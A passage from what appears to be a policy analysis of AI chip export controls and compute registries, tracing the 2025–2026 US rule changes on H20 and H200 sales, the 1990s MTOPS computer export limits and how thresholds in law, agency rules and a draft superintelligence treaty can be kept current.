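| July 2025 | The government agrees to license H20 sales | Narrower |
| January 2026 | BIS opens case-by-case review for chips such as the H200 | Narrower |
| May 2026 | BIS confirms that the controls reach Chinese-owned companies abroad | Unchanged |
| November 2026 | BIS requires licences for some data centres that serve Chinese companies | Wider |

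Three changes widened the controls and three narrowed them, so this record doesn't show that lifting duties is easier. None of the changes moved the performance thresholds in 3A090. The government kept the definition and changed the rules for chips that met it or, in the case of the H20, added a duty for a chip outside it.

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the licence requirement for H20s addressed the risk of the chips ending up in a Chinese supercomputer. It reversed the decision in July, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to trade talks over rare-earth magnets, whose export China had restricted. Nvidia then agreed to pay the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. Officials also pointed out that the H20 was far from Nvidia's best chip, which had been just as true in April. The trade interest therefore explains the reversal better than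 any new evidence about risk does.

The reversal also left the licence requirement in place. The Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* notes that the H20 still needed a licence in December 2025. The government could therefore have stopped sales again by refusing new licences, without writing a new rule.

In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, with the US government taking a 25% share. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for sales to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Exporters must certify that these sales won't delay American customers' orders or use factory capacity those customers need, and must show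 that the buyer will screen remote users.

BIS said the change would secure the national security benefits of American leadership in AI. In its explanation, BIS didn't assess what Chinese developers could train with the newly available chips. It seems to have based the TPP limit on the products companies wanted to sell, since AMD's MI325X, which it names as an example, has a TPP of about 20,900.

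McGuire, in *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, calls the rule incoherent because it accepts that the exports are a serious risk while creating a way to approve them. He calculates that it allows chips 13 times as powerful as those previously allowed, and doubts that the Commerce Department could ever prove an exporter's certificate false. Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the rule could permit up to a million chips. Actual sales may be much lower. ChinaTalk left H200 orders out of its total because they were unconfirmed and seemed stuck in regulatory limbo.

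In each of these cases, a company or government had a lot to gain from narrowing the definition. Registering a chip doesn't stop anyone from selling it, so Nvidia would have far less reason to lobby against an unnecessary registration requirement than against losing a market. Each card owner would save only a few minutes if the requirement ended. It could therefore last for years because nobody cared enough to end it. Canada took 17 years to abolish its long-gun registry, even though many gun owners were angry about it.

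### How computer limits rose in the 1990s

The United States once controlled ordinary computers in much the same way as it now controls AI chips. It measured them in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. In 1992, any computer above 195 MTOPS needed an export licence. In 1996, the government sorted countries into tiers and gave each tier its own limit. The table shows the highest speed that a civilian buyer in China or Russia could normally get without a licence:

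| Announced | Limit (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| Early 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose 27-fold in six years, an average of one doubling about every 15 months. But it didn't rise in the first three and a half years. If computers doubled in speed every 18 months, they became about five times faster while the limit stayed the same.

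Apple's Power Mac G4, launched at the end of August 1999, is the best-known product to cross one of these limits. Exporters had to notify the government before shipping anything above 2,000 MTOPS, which the G4 exceeded, to most countries in the same tier as China and Russia. Apple used this in an advertisement that presented the G4 as a weapon and called it the first personal supercomputer.

The government had already decided that the limit was too low before the G4 launched. Four weeks earlier, the Bureau of Export Administration, which later became BIS, had published a rule, *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999), that called computers of 6,500 MTOPS or less "uncontrollable" because they were so widely available. But Congress had fixed the notification limit in a 1997 law and required a wait of about six months before any increase, so the new limit took effect on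 23 January 2000, less than five months after the launch.

The 1999 rule required Apple to get a licence to sell the G4 to military buyers in China and Russia. For most civilian buyers, Apple could give advance notice and ship unless a government department objected within ten days. The delay was a nuisance for Apple but also brought it free publicity. Popular accounts exaggerate these restrictions. Tom's Hardware, for example, writes that the Pentagon banned sales of the G4 in 50 countries.

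Officials raised the limits mainly because fast computers had become common. McLoughlin and Fergusson write that the January 2002 increase was reportedly a response to Intel's new Itanium chip. The new limit, 190,000 MTOPS, was the speed of a popular server with 32 Itaniums. Congress's auditors found that the Clinton administration had based its increases on which computers were available, without clearly stating which security interests it was protecting. The law at the time did not define "widely available" or "controllable".

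This was a reasonable basis for an export control, since refusing to sell something that buyers can get elsewhere achieves little. But a widely available computer can still do harm. American engineers designed the F-22 fighter with a 958-MTOPS supercomputer, and a computer of that speed could still help design a fighter in 2002. Similarly, an A100 can do as much training in 2026 as it could in 2020. Its age is a reason to remove it from a registry only if officials care about its share of the world's computing power or can no longer keep track of the chip.

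The government kept MTOPS as its measure of computer performance much longer than it kept any of the limits. A Stanford study reported to the government in 1995 that MTOPS was a poor basis for export control. By 2001, three more reports had recommended abandoning it, partly because buyers could link cheap computers into fast clusters, but the government did not replace it until February 2006. The new measure, weighted teraflops, counted operations on numbers of at least 64 bits. AI training mostly uses numbers of 16 bits or fewer, so it would have been a poor guide to AI chips, and BIS introduced the forerunner of TPP in 2022.

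Officials could raise a chip registry's TPP threshold by editing one number. Replacing TPP with the sustained speed of a real training job would mean testing every covered product, and companies that did well under the old measure would probably object.

### Which limits can officials change quickly?

The computer controls show that law does not always make narrowing easier. Raising the notification limit would have narrowed the controls by freeing exporters from a duty, but the 1997 statute required the president to justify any increase to Congress and then wait before it took effect.

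Because of the wait, the licence and notification limits rose at different times. In January 2001, the Clinton administration immediately raised the licence limit for China and Russia from 28,000 to 85,000 MTOPS, but the notification limit was still 12,500. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *White House Announcement of February 3, 2006* (2006) lists the dates. The notification limit rose to 28,000 on 26 February 2001, because of a report sent to Congress the previous August, and to 85,000 on 20 March. Congress had by then shortened the wait to 60 days. An exporter selling a 20,000-MTOPS computer had to give notice in early February but not in early March.

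President Clinton supported ending computer export controls altogether, but kept them because the statute required them. In May 2003, the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing the statutory requirements. A threshold in a statute is therefore hard to remove even when the officials who enforce it want to remove it.

An agency can act much faster. US law lets BIS change export controls without first publishing a proposal and inviting comments, and the January 2026 rule took effect on the day it was published. BIS can extend a control just as quickly, as it did with controls affecting Nvidia in October 2023. This exemption covers export controls, so a domestic registry would probably not have it unless Congress granted it. BIS would normally have to propose a change, read the comments and then issue a final rule, whether it was narrowing the definition or extending it.

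Because agencies can change rules quickly, their rules are also less stable. BIS dropped the AI Diffusion Rule four months after publishing it. A year later, it still had to explain that an older licence requirement it had moved into that rule continued to apply. Owners who expect another reversal may put off registering their chips.

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would let the head of its technical body immediately change the size of cluster that countries must declare, if waiting would pose a security risk. The change would expire after 30 days unless the treaty's Executive Council approved it. Any member could veto it, and at first the only members would be the United States and China.

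Suppose the technical body lowers the limit from 16 H100-equivalents to 8 because someone has found a way to train dangerous models with much less compute. Countries would have to declare clusters of 9 to 16. If China or the United States then refused to approve the change, the limit would go back to 16 after a month. Since the treaty only requires countries to update their registers every 90 days, a temporary change could begin and end between two updates. Inspectors would learn little from the change unless the technical body also demanded an extra update.

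This procedure makes it easier to extend the definition quickly than to narrow it quickly, because only a security risk can justify an urgent change. After the 30 days, either country can block a permanent change in either direction, so the initial definition matters a great deal. Aarne and Petrie expect countries to keep renegotiating such thresholds, tightening them if oversight works badly and loosening them if the technology proves less dangerous than they feared. Renegotiation would be difficult if one country benefited from keeping the thresholds unchanged.

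### Why a fixed limit goes out of date

A fixed limit covers too much as hardware improves. By 2004, new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so the 1996 limit of 7,000 would have covered many of them. The treaty's cluster limit has the same weakness. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in mid-2025, which very few hobbyists could afford. If the price of computing power halves every two years, the same capacity will cost about $125,000 in 2029 and $31,000 in 2033. By then, a small office might exceed the limit without meaning to.

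The limit also becomes under-inclusive, because better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given capability. If that computation falls threefold a year, a limit meant to stop owners from reaching the same capability in the same time has to fall just as fast:

new limit = 16 ÷ 3<sup>years</sup>

The next table compares this with a limit that rises by about 41% a year, so that it keeps covering equipment of the same price. Both are in H100-equivalents.

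| Years after the start | Limit that tracks capability | Limit that tracks price |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 16 |
| 1 | 5.3 | 23 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 32 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 45 |

After three years, the limit that tracks capability would be lower than a single H100. Two RTX 5090s in one computer would exceed it, since each counts as about 0.42 H100s by TPP. A few months later, one card would exceed it. The cluster rule would then register individual gaming cards, which its supporters wanted to avoid.

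Threefold is also the low end of the estimates Barnett cites. At the high end, a factor of 60, the limit would have to fall to about 0.27 within a year. The treaty's drafters accept that they might have to lower the limit to 8, but at a threefold rate this would offset less than eight months of algorithmic progress. They rely mainly on a ban on research into better algorithms. Without that ban, a cluster limit that spares hobbyists can't hold capability constant for long.

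A government that only wants to watch the leading developers can raise the limit over time and stop tracking weaker chips. If a government is worried about a fixed danger, the A100 matters more as algorithms improve, until so many other chips can do the same job that registering A100s no longer helps.

### Indexes, reviews and expiry dates

One remedy is an indexed threshold, which changes automatically with a published figure, such as the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter. Epoch AI finds that this figure has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At that rate, a limit of 16 H100-equivalents would rise to 40 after one year and 100 after two. Companies could predict the change, and nobody would need to pass a new law.

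However, this index would account only for hardware growth. A limit tied to algorithmic progress would need an agreed figure for that progress, and current estimates differ by a factor of 20. An automatic increase would also take effect whether or not it was safe. McGuire raises a related concern about the January 2026 rule's 50% cap on shipments to China. If BIS applied the same formula to the newer GB300, he calculates, it could allow sales of 2.5 million in 2027, without anyone having decided that this number was acceptable.

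Scheduled reviews let officials decide whether to change a limit. In July 1999, the Clinton administration promised to review its computer limits every six months, and the Federal Register (2000) repeats that promise in the rule raising the limit to 28,000. The reviews worked in the sense that officials announced three more increases in the next 18 months, after three and a half years without any. But they never lowered a limit. Because computers were getting faster and exporters were asking for higher limits, a review that mainly considered what was on the market was likely to end in an increase.

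Reviews of a chip registry should therefore consider both how many ordinary devices the current limit covers and how large a model someone could train while staying below it. If both had grown, officials would have to choose between more paperwork and more risk, and could explain their choice publicly. A yearly review is probably enough for individual chips, since makers usually release a new generation every year or two. Reviewing cluster limits every six months would be safer if algorithms improve as fast as the estimates suggest.

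An expiry date ends a duty unless somebody renews it. It would help with entries that nobody cares enough to remove, because officials who wanted to keep them would have to argue for renewal. Expiry dates don't always work, though. The main US export control law expired in August 1994, but presidents kept its rules in force under emergency powers. The 1999 changes to the computer limits still relied on those powers.

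Expiry dates also work better for reporting duties than for records. If a registry deleted gaming cards after three years because legislators had no time to renew the rule, officials might never find most of the cards again. A better rule would let the duty to report resales expire but keep the original entry, which costs almost nothing to store.
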